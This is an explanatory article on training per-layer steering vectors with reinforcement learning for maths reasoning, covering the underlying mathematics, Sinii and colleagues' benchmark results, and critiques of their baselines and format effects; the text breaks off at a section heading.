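# Steering vectors and bias terms trained by reinforcement learning for reasoning

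## What steering vectors and reinforcement learning on maths problems are

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal state while it runs, in order to change what it writes. The model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, stay the same. Early uses included shifting the sentiment of a text. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) applied the method to mathematics. They trained one vector per layer by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and recovered most of the accuracy that comes from training every weight the same way. Their result bears on a dispute about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or mostly makes it use the ones it already had.

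### Layers and the residual stream

Most language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). A transformer turns each token into a vector of d numbers and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba that many of these experiments use, has 28 layers and d = 3,584.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard picture of what happens between a transformer's input and output. Each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream. Each layer takes the stream as input, computes something from it, and adds the result back. At any depth, the stream is therefore the original token vector plus everything the earlier layers have added.

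Each layer makes two such additions. The first comes from attention, which brings in information from other positions in the text. The second comes from the feed-forward block (also called the MLP), which works on each position separately. If x is the stream entering the layer and LN is a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the layer computes

y = x + Attention(LN(x))

z = y + MLP(LN(y))

and hands z to the next layer. After the last layer the model multiplies the stream by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text, and goes round again.

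### Why a steering vector is a bias term

Write h for the residual stream at the output of some layer. Steering replaces it with

h′ = h + s

where s is a vector of d numbers, the same for every prompt and every token position.

This turns out to be a very ordinary thing to do to a neural network. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, write the feed-forward block as

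MLP(u) = f(uW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

Here W₁ and W₂ are matrices, f is a nonlinear function, and b₁ and b₂ are bias terms, meaning constants that the block adds whatever its input happens to be. Now add s to the layer's output, with u standing for LN(y):

z + s = y + f(uW₁ + b₁)W₂ + (b₂ + s)

Adding s to the stream is the same operation as adding s to the last bias of the feed-forward block. Training only such vectors is therefore called bias-only adaptation. Vakada, Li and Ji (2026), in *Label-Free Steering*, write the block without an output bias, so the trained vector takes that bias's place. In Qwen2.5-7B, one vector per layer comes to 28 × 3,584 = 100,352 parameters, or roughly one for every 76,000 of the model's about 7.6 billion.

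A steering vector is constant, but it can have quite different effects at different points in a solution. Suppose a vector at the last layer raises the logit of one token by 2, which multiplies the token's odds by e², or about 7.4. If the token's probability was 50 percent, it rises to about 88 percent. If it was 1 percent, it rises to about 7 percent, and if it was one in a million, it rises to only about seven in a million. A vector at an earlier layer also passes through the nonlinear layers above it, so its effect on the output depends on the text.

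Researchers obtain steering vectors by subtraction or gradient descent. For subtraction, they run the model on contrasting prompts, such as love and hate, and take the difference in activations at some layer. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) used a single pair of prompts, while *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) used a dataset of pairs. For gradient descent, they train the vector while keeping the model frozen. *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022) used this method to find the vector that made a given sentence most probable. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024) applied it to preference data because raw differences in activations may not match the desired behaviour.

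In a separate line of work, Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2021) trained only the existing bias terms of BERT, an older kind of language model that fills in missing words, plus a small classifier for each task. Their method, *BitFit*, trained biases that made up less than 0.1 percent of the model's parameters. On GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tasks, the larger BERT model averaged 84.2 with this method and 84.1 when they trained all of its parameters. In the smaller BERT, training the biases averaged 82.4, while training an equal number of randomly chosen weights averaged 78.5. Full fine-tuning did better on a reading-comprehension task once the training set grew large. Ben-Zaken and colleagues took their results as support for the idea that fine-tuning exposes existing capabilities rather than teaching new ones. However, their training was supervised, with labelled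 examples, and most of the tasks involved classifying sentences, which is a different sort of test from working through a maths problem over hundreds of tokens.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is the usual small-scale alternative to bias-only training. It freezes each weight matrix W, trains two thin matrices A and B, and adds their product to W, so uW becomes uW + uAB. If W is 3,584 by 3,584 and the thin matrices have rank 4 (A has four columns and B has four rows), LoRA trains 28,672 numbers instead of 12.8 million. The term LoRA adds, uAB, changes with the input u, whereas a steering vector s is the same for every input. Sinii and colleagues therefore note that LoRA adapters can be viewed as adaptive steering vectors.

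### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Nearly all of this work uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that comes from *Tulu 3* (2024). Earlier reinforcement learning for chatbots used a reward model, a second network trained on human preferences to score answers. RLVR replaces the reward model with a program that gives a fixed reward if the answer is correct and no reward otherwise.

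For maths, one round of training goes like this:

1. The model samples N complete solutions to the same problem. Each is a rollout. Because the model draws tokens at random according to its own probabilities, the rollouts differ.
2. A program looks for a final answer inside a LaTeX "boxed" command and compares it with the reference answer. A match earns 1 and anything else earns 0.
3. The training code subtracts a baseline, roughly the average reward on that problem, from each rollout's reward. The remainder is the rollout's advantage.
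4. It then adjusts the trainable parameters so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less so.

The check covers only the boxed final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning still gets the full reward. If the right number isn't boxed, the solution gets no reward.

The mathematics behind step 4 is short, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, gives it in full. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model writes solution y to problem x, and r(x, y) the reward. The quantity to maximise is the expected reward

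J = Σ π(y | x) r(x, y)

summed over all possible solutions y. Its gradient, the direction in which to move the parameters, contains ∇π(y | x), and nobody can add that up over every possible text. But ∇π = π ∇ log π, which follows from differentiating the logarithm. Substituting this turns the sum back into an average over solutions the model itself writes:

∇J = E[ r(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x) ]

A few rollouts are enough to estimate that average. The log-probability of a solution is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, which the model already computes.

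The estimate is noisy, and this is where the baseline comes in. For any number b that does not depend on the sampled solution, the average of b ∇ log π is b times the gradient of the total probability. The total probability is always 1, so that gradient is zero. Subtracting b therefore leaves the expected gradient alone, and a good choice of b cuts the noise a great deal. The result is the policy gradient in the form these experiments use:

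∇J = E[ a(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x) ], with a(x, y) = r(x, y) − b(x)

Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage because the reward does not indicate which step was good. The formula is the same whichever parameters one trains. Full fine-tuning takes the gradient with respect to every weight, LoRA with respect to A and B, and bias-only adaptation with respect to the vectors s.

### An example with four rollouts

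Suppose the answer to a problem is 12, and the model's four rollouts end in 12, 10, 14 and 10. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their mean is 0.25. Three common methods turn these rewards into advantages as follows.

| Recipe | Correct rollout | Each wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean as baseline | 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 | 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 |
| RLOO (mean of the other three) | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 1/3 = −0.33 |
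| GRPO (plain mean, then divide by the standard deviation, 0.433) | 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73 | −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58 |

RLOO stands for REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, where REINFORCE is the basic policy-gradient method. *Back to Basics* (2024) credits the estimator to Kool and colleagues in 2019 and argues for using it on language models. Leaving a rollout out of its own baseline makes the baseline independent of that rollout, as the argument above requires, so the gradient estimate stays unbiased. The change is slight in practice, because the RLOO advantage always equals the plain-mean advantage times N/(N − 1). This factor is 4/3 for the four rollouts here and 16/15 for sixteen, and a small change in the learning rate has the same effect. It therefore makes little practical difference that *Small Vectors, Big Effects* names RLOO as its objective but writes the baseline as the plain mean.

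GRPO, or Group Relative Policy Optimization, comes from the DeepSeekMath paper by researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek. It divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards for each problem, so the scaling varies between problems. When two of four rollouts are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, and GRPO doubles the advantages calculated by subtracting the mean alone. When one of sixteen is correct, the standard deviation is 0.24, and GRPO roughly quadruples them. Problems that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves therefore get extra weight. The textbook describes this as a bias that may be useful, since a rare success on a hard problem may be especially worth learning from. Standard GRPO also limits how far one batch of rollouts can shift the model's probabilities and penalises drift from the starting model, although many reasoning projects switch the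 penalty off.

In all three recipes, if the rollouts for a problem all fail or all succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update. A model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time has about a 15 percent chance of producing at least one correct solution in sixteen tries, and it learns from the problem only when it does. With a 0-or-1 reward and no outside help, training therefore has to start from solutions the model can already sometimes produce.

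### The problem sets

Some of the experiments train on the training portions of GSM8K and MATH, two older collections. Others use DeepScaleR, a set of about 40,000 problem-answer pairs which, according to Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025), in *Tina*, draws on the AIME and AMC competitions and two further collections, Omni-MATH and STILL. The tests are mostly these:

| Benchmark | Contents |
|---|---|
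| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic |
| MATH-500 | 500 competition problems of varying difficulty, from the MATH collection |
| AIME24, AIME25 | 30 problems each, from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination: algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics at a hard high-school level |
| AMC23 | 40 problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competition |
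| Minerva | 272 quantitative problems at roughly undergraduate level, in physics, chemistry, biology and economics among other fields |
| OlympiadBench | Problems at the level of the olympiads, the hardest school competitions |

Because the test sets differ in size, one AIME problem is worth 3.3 percentage points and one MATH-500 problem 0.2. The score from a single pass over the AIME can easily change by several points through luck, so Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues average 32 attempts per problem on the AIME and AMC sets.

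### The elicitation claim and its rival

The elicitation claim is that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model use abilities it already had and creates few new ones. In May 2025, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues set out to test a version of this claim in which the pretrained network already has the skills needed for step-by-step reasoning and reinforcement learning amplifies them. They cited two other papers from that spring, one by Liu and colleagues on whether "aha moments" arise in training and one by Shah and colleagues on reflection in pretrained models.

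A month earlier, Wang and colleagues had proposed a similar but more specific idea. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with LoRA and reinforcement learning, spending an estimated $9 on the best version, and hypothesised that the training had mainly taught the model the format of a good solution and left its knowledge unchanged. Their choice of model favoured this hypothesis, because the model had already been distilled (trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1) and so had most of its reasoning ability before they began.

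The rival view is that reinforcement learning produces behaviour the model did not have before. Sinii and colleagues attribute this view to the developers of OpenAI's o1 and of R1, which DeepSeek described in a January 2025 paper. The examples they mention are self-reflection, where a model reviews and corrects its own work, and the sudden "aha" moment, where it stops partway through a solution and tries another approach.

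Steering vectors look like a good way to test the two views because they have so few parameters. A hundred thousand constants, identical for every problem, can hardly store a method for solving equations. If training them recovers most of the gains from full fine-tuning, the method was presumably already in the frozen weights. This inference assumes that a steering vector can only amplify features the network already contains and cannot create new ones. Sinii and colleagues call this a working assumption.

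## Training one vector per layer to match full fine-tuning

*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* exists in two versions, which use the same method but report different experiments. Sinii and colleagues presented the first at an ICML workshop in 2025, covering four models trained on GSM8K and MATH. For the second, published at EMNLP in November 2025, they trained on the DeepScaleR problems, used harder tests, and included a model with 14 billion parameters, the largest they tried.

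### The gradient of one vector

Every vector starts at zero, so before the first update the steered model is identical to the base model. Take one layer and write h_t for the residual stream at its output, at token position t. Steering then gives

h′_t = h_t + s

To apply the policy gradient to s, one needs the derivative of log π(y | x) with respect to s. The vector enters the calculation once at each position, so the chain rule gives one term per position:

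∂ log π(y | x) / ∂s = Σ_t (∂h′_t / ∂s) · (∂ log π(y | x) / ∂h′_t)

The model computes h_t before it adds s, so h_t does not depend on s, and ∂h′_t / ∂s is just the identity matrix. That leaves

∇J = E[ a(x, y) Σ_t g_t ], with g_t = ∂ log π(y | x) / ∂h′_t

Each g_t is a list of d numbers. It gives the direction in which a small change to the stream at position t would make the solution more probable, including any effect on later tokens that attend to position t.

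Full fine-tuning also computes these g_t to get the weight gradients. For W₂, the last matrix in the feed-forward block, the gradient is the advantage times Σ_t m_tᵀ g_t, where m_t is the row of activations that W₂ multiplies. The factor m_t lets training push the stream in different directions at different tokens. The vector's gradient lacks this factor, so if the g_t at half the positions are equal and opposite to those at the other half, the sum is zero and the vector doesn't change. The vector can only learn a push that helps on balance across all positions and problems.

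Consider again four rollouts of which one is correct, with advantages of 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. If G₁ to G₄ are the sums of g_t for each rollout, the update to s is proportional to

0.75 G₁ − 0.25 (G₂ + G₃ + G₄) = 0.75 [ G₁ − (G₂ + G₃ + G₄)/3 ]

The vector moves along the correct rollout's total gradient minus the average total gradient of the wrong ones. This is a bit like making a steering vector by subtracting activations, except that the update subtracts gradients, and the contrast is between the model's own right and wrong solutions.

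At the last layer, g_t has a simple form if one ignores the final normalisation. Let U_v be the unembedding vector for token v, p(v) the probability the model gave to v as the next token, and w the token it actually wrote. Differentiating the logarithm of the softmax gives

g_t = U_w − Σ_v p(v) U_v

If the model was almost certain to write w, the two terms nearly cancel, and that position contributes almost nothing. Most of the training signal at this layer therefore comes from tokens the model was less certain about.

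Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and d = 4,096, so one vector per layer adds up to 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 trainable numbers, about 0.0016 percent of the model's 8 billion parameters.

### Four models on GSM8K and MATH

The workshop experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (a variant with extra training on mathematics), Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The last model had already been instruction-tuned, so its "base" score already reflects that tuning. Sinii and colleagues trained each model on either 8,790 GSM8K problems or 12,000 MATH problems. They tested it on 500 problems from each collection and averaged the scores over eight sampled solutions per problem.

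They also trained rank-4 LoRA adapters on the last matrix of each feed-forward block. In Llama-3.1-8B, where that matrix has 14,336 rows and 4,096 columns, the adapters have 4 × (14,336 + 4,096) × 32 = 2,359,296 parameters, or 18 times as many as the vectors.

Each cell gives the vectors' score minus that of full fine-tuning, in percentage points, with the same difference for LoRA in parentheses:

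| Trained on → tested on | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K → GSM8K | −5.1 (−2.4) | −6.6 (−1.1) | −6.1 (−2.3) | 0.0 (−1.8) |
| GSM8K → MATH | +7.9 (+8.5) | −4.2 (−1.6) | +6.0 (+2.4) | +1.9 (+2.4) |
| MATH → MATH | +6.9 (+9.2) | −5.2 (−1.1) | −5.3 (−3.1) | −1.6 (−2.0) |
| MATH → GSM8K | +1.0 (+4.0) | −6.2 (−0.7) | −6.9 (+0.4) | −1.0 (0.0) |

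In seven of the sixteen comparisons, the vectors scored between 5 and 7 points below full fine-tuning. Three of these involve Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and three involve Llama-3.1-8B. The vectors still recovered 80 to 94 percent of the gain from full fine-tuning in these seven cases. For example, Llama-3.1-8B went from 1.1 to 70.4 percent on GSM8K with vectors and to 76.5 percent with full fine-tuning, so the vectors recovered 92 percent of the gain.

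In those same seven cases, LoRA cut the average gap from 5.9 points to 1.5, a reduction of about three quarters. It closed the gap completely only once, when Llama-3.1-8B was trained on MATH and tested on GSM8K, so Sinii and colleagues overstate the result when they say LoRA "always bridges the remaining gap". They attribute the vectors' shortfall to adding the same offset to every token. But the adapters also have many more parameters than the vectors, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of a token-specific offset from the benefit of extra capacity.

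The vectors beat full fine-tuning in five comparisons. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, they scored 51.4 percent on MATH against 44.5 percent for full fine-tuning when both had trained on MATH. Sinii and colleagues suggest that updating so few parameters acts as regularisation, which stops the model from fitting quirks of the training problems. That's plausible, particularly for the models that trained on GSM8K and did better on MATH.

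But the full fine-tuning run may have gone badly. Full fine-tuning can change 1.5 billion weights, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain why it scored 7 points below the vectors, and LoRA beat it by even more. The learning rate for full fine-tuning was 2 × 10⁻⁵ on both small Qwen models, twenty times the rate for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Different models need different rates, so this difference alone doesn't show that the rate was too high, but a better-tuned run might have erased the vectors' lead.

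### Seven models on DeepScaleR

The EMNLP experiments drop GSM8K and test on AIME24, AIME25, AMC23, MATH-500, Minerva and OlympiadBench. *Think small*, a conference poster by Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, lists the averages over these six tests. The last column gives the share of the gain recovered.

| Model | Base | Vectors | Full fine-tuning | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
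| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 18.1 | 33.9 | 33.6 | 102% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 24.8 | 43.3 | 43.5 | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.3 | 23.2 | 22.7 | 102% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2 | 36.4 | 37.1 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.1 | 42.3 | 41.3 | 107% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.9 | 9.1 | 11.5 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.7 | 26.1 | 26.1 | 100% |

Sinii and colleagues describe the vectors as matching the accuracy of fully trained models. That is fair for six of the seven models. The exception is Llama-3.1-8B, which gained 5.2 points with the vectors and 7.6 with full fine-tuning, itself a small improvement. Where the vectors' share of the full fine-tuning gain exceeds 100 percent, their lead is one point or less, which is no reason to think they are better.

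The results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B changed most between the two versions. Its vectors trailed full fine-tuning by 4 to 7 points on GSM8K and MATH in the earlier version but match it in this one. The training problems and the tests both changed, so it is hard to tell why the gap closed.

The gap between the two methods can also vary by test, which an average doesn't show. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii and colleagues list separate scores for two of the models. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vectors and full fine-tuning scored similarly on the four larger tests: 79.8 and 79.6 respectively on MATH-500, 42.8 and 41.7 on OlympiadBench, 35.8 and 37.3 on Minerva, and 63.3 and 64.2 on AMC23. Full fine-tuning led by 30.0 to 18.9 on AIME24, and the vectors led by 17.8 to 13.3 on AIME25.

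An 11-point difference on AIME is only about three problems out of 30. The separate AIME scores are all multiples of 1/90, as they would be if each were the average of three single passes over 30 problems. The overall averages don't quite equal the mean of the six listed scores, probably because they are based on the 32 attempts per problem that Sinii and colleagues describe.

### Memory, communication and time

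Reinforcement learning on a language model usually involves two copies of the model. One produces the rollouts, using software built for fast generation, and the other computes gradients and updates the parameters. After each update, the training copy has to send its new parameters to the generating copy, a step called weight broadcast. This step only has to send the steering vectors if they are the only parameters being trained.

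For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Sinii and colleagues report these costs:

| Cost | Full fine-tuning | Vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser memory | 7.5 GB | 128 KB |
| Weight broadcast, per update | 5.32 s | 0.07 s |
| Weight broadcast, whole run | 28 min | 22 s |

A whole run here is 314 updates, or about one pass through DeepScaleR. The optimiser, which turns gradients into parameter changes, keeps running statistics on every trainable parameter. The memory figures work out to one byte per parameter, but Adam, the optimiser in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, normally stores two 32-bit numbers for each, which would make the totals about 60 GB and 1 MB. The ratio between the methods is roughly 60,000 to 1 either way.

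The time saving comes from broadcasting, which is only a small part of training. The model still has to generate the rollouts, and in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* each update uses 128 problems with 16 rollouts each, or 2,048 solutions. Backpropagation still has to pass through every layer to reach the first vector, although the code can skip the gradients of the weight matrices. The GSM8K and MATH runs took from about 2.5 to about 120 hours on 16 H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips, so half an hour is a modest saving. The memory saving is bigger, since 60 GB of optimiser statistics would fill most of an H100.

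### Greedy decoding and the choice of baseline

The share of full fine-tuning's gain that the vectors recover depends on the base score used. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii and colleagues report two base scores for each model, one with greedy decoding and one sampled at temperature 1. They sampled the trained models at temperature 1.

| Average over six tests | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
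|---|---|---|
| Base, temperature 1 | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Base, greedy | 24.8 | 21.5 |
| Vectors, temperature 1 | 42.9 | 25.8 |
| Full fine-tuning, temperature 1 | 43.8 | 26.4 |
| Share recovered, from the temperature-1 base | 28.6 / 29.5 = 97% | 14.1 / 14.7 = 96% |
| Share recovered, from the greedy base | 18.1 / 19.0 = 95% | 4.3 / 4.9 = 88% |

The first two rows differ only in how the base model is decoded, not in training. Switching from temperature 1 to greedy decoding raises Qwen's score by 10.5 points, which is 36 percent of the 29.5 points that full fine-tuning adds to the temperature-1 score. For Llama, the switch adds 9.8 points, or 67 percent of the 14.7 points that full fine-tuning adds.

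Greedy decoding helps this much because sampling can pick a wrong token at any step, and a long solution has many steps. Suppose one sampled token in a thousand is an error that ruins the solution. A 500-token solution would then avoid every such error only about 61 percent of the time. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so it avoids these errors as long as that token is a correct one.

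Reinforcement learning makes the model do something similar on its own. Correct rollouts tend to be free of slips, so training makes slips less likely, and the decoding method then makes little difference. Switching from sampling to greedy decoding changed the fully fine-tuned Qwen model's score from 43.8 to 46.0 and the score of the model with vectors from 42.9 to 42.6. Before training, the same switch added 10.5 points.

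Both baselines are legitimate. The temperature-1 score is where training starts, so it is the right baseline for measuring everything that training changed. The base model can reach the greedy score without any training, just by using greedy decoding, so the greedy baseline is more informative about whether training made the model better at mathematics. Against that baseline, the Llama gain is 4.9 points instead of 14.7.

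The comparison is stricter when every model uses greedy decoding. For Qwen, the base model scores 24.8, the vectors 42.6 and full fine-tuning 46.0, so the vectors recover 17.8 of the 21.2 points gained by full fine-tuning, or 84 percent. The gap between the vectors and full fine-tuning grows from 0.9 to 3.4 points. For Llama, full fine-tuning scores 28.4 with greedy decoding. The greedy scores reported for its vectors are unusable because they match the temperature-1 scores to the last decimal, presumably through a copying error.

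The error bars on these averages are mostly a few tenths of a point, which makes the comparison look more precise than it is. Sinii and colleagues tested each trained model with three evaluation seeds and averaged the results, so the error bars reflect randomness in sampling answers but not in training. Training again with a different seed could give a different result, and a difference of 0.9 points might well change sign.

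### Base scores near zero

Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 0.63 percent of the GSM8K problems before training, or about 25 of 4,000 attempts. After reinforcement learning on GSM8K, it solved 73.8 percent with vectors and 78.9 percent with full fine-tuning. Taken at face value, these scores mean that adding one constant vector to each layer took the model from being unable to do grade-school arithmetic to being fairly good at it.

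The other scores make that reading hard to believe and suggest that something other than arithmetic was keeping the base models near zero. The same untrained model scored 1.51 percent on MATH, more than twice its GSM8K score, although MATH consists of harder, competition problems. A model that lacked only mathematical skill should do better on GSM8K. Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.1 percent on GSM8K, while its instruction-tuned version scored 66.0 percent.

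Part of the difficulty is that base models don't stop generating. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) tested the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model on eight benchmarks with a limit of 2,048 new tokens, and the model reached the limit on almost every problem. Lyu had to leave it out of the main analysis because the program that extracted stated answers could not read enough of its outputs.

One would expect this from a base model, because it was trained to predict the next token of existing text, and a page with one maths problem often continues with another. *Position* (2025), a paper on the pitfalls of testing base models for reasoning, includes a case where a base model writes a wrong answer and then explains why it is wrong, as a textbook might, so it would be a mistake to mark the first answer as the model's final answer.

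Reinforcement learning rewards only boxed answers, so early in training, rewarded and unrewarded rollouts may differ largely in whether the model finished and boxed its answer. A constant vector is well suited to encoding a general preference of that kind.

Researchers have estimated the size of this effect by rewarding format alone. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), this raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by about 29 points on MATH-500 and by about 11 on average over several benchmarks. In the workshop experiments, full fine-tuning on MATH raised the same model by 41.7 points. The settings differ, so the comparison is rough, but format could easily account for more than half of that gain. Lyu cites a similar result by Shao and colleagues for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where rewarding the model just for producing a boxed answer raised its MATH-500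 score by 13.8 points, about half the gain from the true reward.

Formatting explains only part of the improvement, however. In the first of these experiments, accuracy rose with the number of boxed answers, but on MATH-500, Minerva and OlympiadBench it kept rising after that number levelled off. The later improvement may well come from better reasoning.

Lyu's own measurements also show that not every gain comes from format. Lyu scored the same outputs with two programs, one copied from public evaluation code and one that also accepts answers stated in plain text. On multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, 82 percent of the gain reported for four 7-billion-parameter models disappeared with the second program. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, almost none of the gain disappeared, since models boxed 96 to 97 percent of their readable answers both before and after training. For a 32-billion-parameter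 model trained with a different recipe, format accounted for about 2 percent of the gain even on the multiple-choice tests, with a wide margin of error. The amount of format gain thus depends on the model, the prompt and the program that reads the answers, so researchers have to measure it in each case.

The small format effect that Lyu found on MATH-500 is somewhat at odds with the large effect of training on format rewards. Lyu's figure of 96 to 97 percent excludes solutions with no readable answer, which are the ones a format reward teaches the model to avoid. Format rewards may also change the style of the whole solution, which could improve the arithmetic in it.

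All this tends to overstate how well the vectors match full fine-tuning. If both methods teach the model to finish and box its answer, the points gained that way count towards both methods' gains and push the share recovered towards 100 percent. On GSM8K with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the vectors recovered 73.2 of the 78.3 points gained by full fine-tuning, or 94 percent. If, hypothetically, 50 of those points came from format, the vectors would have recovered 23.2 of the remaining 28.3, or 82 percent. Any large number would have the same effect.

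Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is probably the cleanest case, because it could already finish an answer before training. On GSM8K, the vectors and full fine-tuning both raised its score from 66.0 to 87.2 percent. Some of that gain will be sharpening that greedy decoding provides without training, because the starting score came from sampled solutions. On the six harder tests, full fine-tuning added 4.9 points to the greedy baseline and the vectors added 4.3.

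## Training a single vector at one layer

When every layer has a vector, it is hard to tell what any one of them contributes. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii and colleagues therefore also trained vectors one at a time. They added a vector to one layer's output, froze everything else and ran the same reinforcement learning, repeating this for each of the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

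### Accuracy by depth

The table gives average scores over the six tests. Layer numbers start at 0, so the last layer is 27 in Qwen and 31 in Llama.

| Vector at | Qwen, temperature 1 | Qwen, greedy | Llama, temperature 1 | Llama, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No layer (untrained) | 14.3 | 24.8 | 11.7 | 21.5 |
| Layer 0 | 34.6 | 37.4 | 21.1 | 23.6 |
| Layer 2 | 35.2 | 41.7 | 22.8 | 24.2 |
| Layer 9 | 37.4 | 40.5 | 24.7 | 25.5 |
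| Second-to-last layer | 37.5 | 39.6 | 20.1 | 23.1 |
| Last layer | 30.4 | 38.7 | 14.7 | 21.6 |
| Every layer | 42.9 | 42.6 | 25.8 | unusable |

Training a vector at one of Qwen's best single layers, including 14, 16 and 25, gave a score of about 40 at temperature 1, compared with 42.9 for vectors at every layer. That is roughly 90 percent of the gain with one twenty-eighth of the parameters. Llama's best single layer was 9, where a vector added 13.0 of the 14.1 points gained with vectors at every layer.

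The choice of layer matters less than one might expect, since even a vector at layer 0 produced about 70 percent of the all-layer gain in both models. In Llama, the last layer was the weakest by a wide margin, and its vector gained only 0.1 points with greedy decoding. No later layers process a vector added there, so it favours much the same tokens at every position. Most of its effect is on the first word of the solution.

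No single layer matched the full set, so Sinii and colleagues conclude that the improvement is distributed across layers. This is true in a limited sense, but one layer supplied 90 percent of the improvement, which would be impossible if each layer supplied a separate part. The scores suggest instead that training a vector at any one of many layers can produce largely the same improvement.

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, found a similar pattern in other models. They trained vectors to imitate a model that had already been through reinforcement learning. A fixed vector worked well at low and middle layers but got worse near the output. LoRA and full training, restricted to the same layer as the vector, worked at every depth they tried. The gradients were about as large near the output as at low layers, so a weak training signal doesn't explain the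 difference.

They then let the strength of the push vary from token to token:

h′ = h + b σ(a · h)

Here a and b are trained vectors, and σ turns the product a · h into a number between 0 and 1. The added vector always points along b, but its size depends on the current token. Cai and colleagues tested this method at four late layers, and it beat the fixed vector at all of them. A constant-strength version with the same number of parameters did not reproduce the improvement. Near the output, σ was mostly close to 0 or 1, so b was usually added either almost in full or hardly at all. In the lower and middle layers, σ took a broad range of values. Cai and colleagues suggest that a fixed vector needs nonlinear layers above it to make its effect depend on the context, and few such layers remain near the output.

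### The dip at layers 23 and 24

Qwen's scores dropped sharply near the last layer and then recovered. With greedy decoding, vectors at layers 22 to 25 scored 37.1, 31.4, 33.4 and 40.8. The MATH-500 score also fell, from 75.5 at layer 22 to 60.4 at layer 23, so the dip isn't just chance on a few AIME problems.

To find the cause, Sinii and colleagues trained vectors at each point between the feed-forward blocks of layers 24 and 25. A vector placed just after layer 25's first normalisation did about as well as one at the layer's output. They conclude that this normalisation limits the effect of vectors added before it. It rescales the residual stream to a standard size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, so a vector can have little effect if it is small compared with the stream or lies mostly in coordinates with small multipliers.

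This shows where the effect is lost, but it can't be the whole explanation, because only attention uses the output of that normalisation. The residual stream bypasses it and carries the vector to the end of layer 25, so a vector at layer 24 could in principle have the same direct effect as one at layer 25. Perhaps the layer-24 vector also has harmful side effects inside layer 25, or perhaps training failed to find a good vector. Every layer has such a normalisation, and the experiment doesn't explain why this one causes trouble.

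### Why greedy decoding closes the gap

With greedy decoding, the Qwen vectors at layers 12, 14, 15 and 17 scored between 42.7 and 43.9, about the same as the 42.6 for vectors at every layer. Layer 15 scored highest, but its lead came from AMC23, where it scored 70.0 against 59.2 for vectors at every layer. That difference is about four problems out of 40, so the result is better treated as a tie. Full fine-tuning scored higher, at 46.0.

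Sinii and colleagues think the single-layer vectors change the right mechanisms but lack the capacity to lower the model's entropy enough. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. Suppose a solution has three critical steps, and a vector raises the probability of the right token at each step from 40 to 60 percent. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, now gets all three steps right, but sampling does so only 0.6³, or about 22 percent, of the time. Raising the probability to 95 percent would make no difference to greedy decoding, but sampling would then succeed about 86 percent of the time.

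Lowering entropy means raising the probability of whichever token is already most likely, and that token changes from one position to the next. A constant vector can only do this indirectly, by shifting the residual stream so that later layers favor the leading token more strongly. Vectors at every layer can do this in many more places.

The scores fit this account. Switching from sampling to greedy decoding added 6.5 points for Qwen with a single vector at layer 2, but made almost no difference with vectors at every layer. The same switch raised Llama's score with a vector at layer 10 from 23.4 to 26.6, though there is no usable greedy score for Llama with vectors at every layer.

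### Whether an early vector becomes a later one

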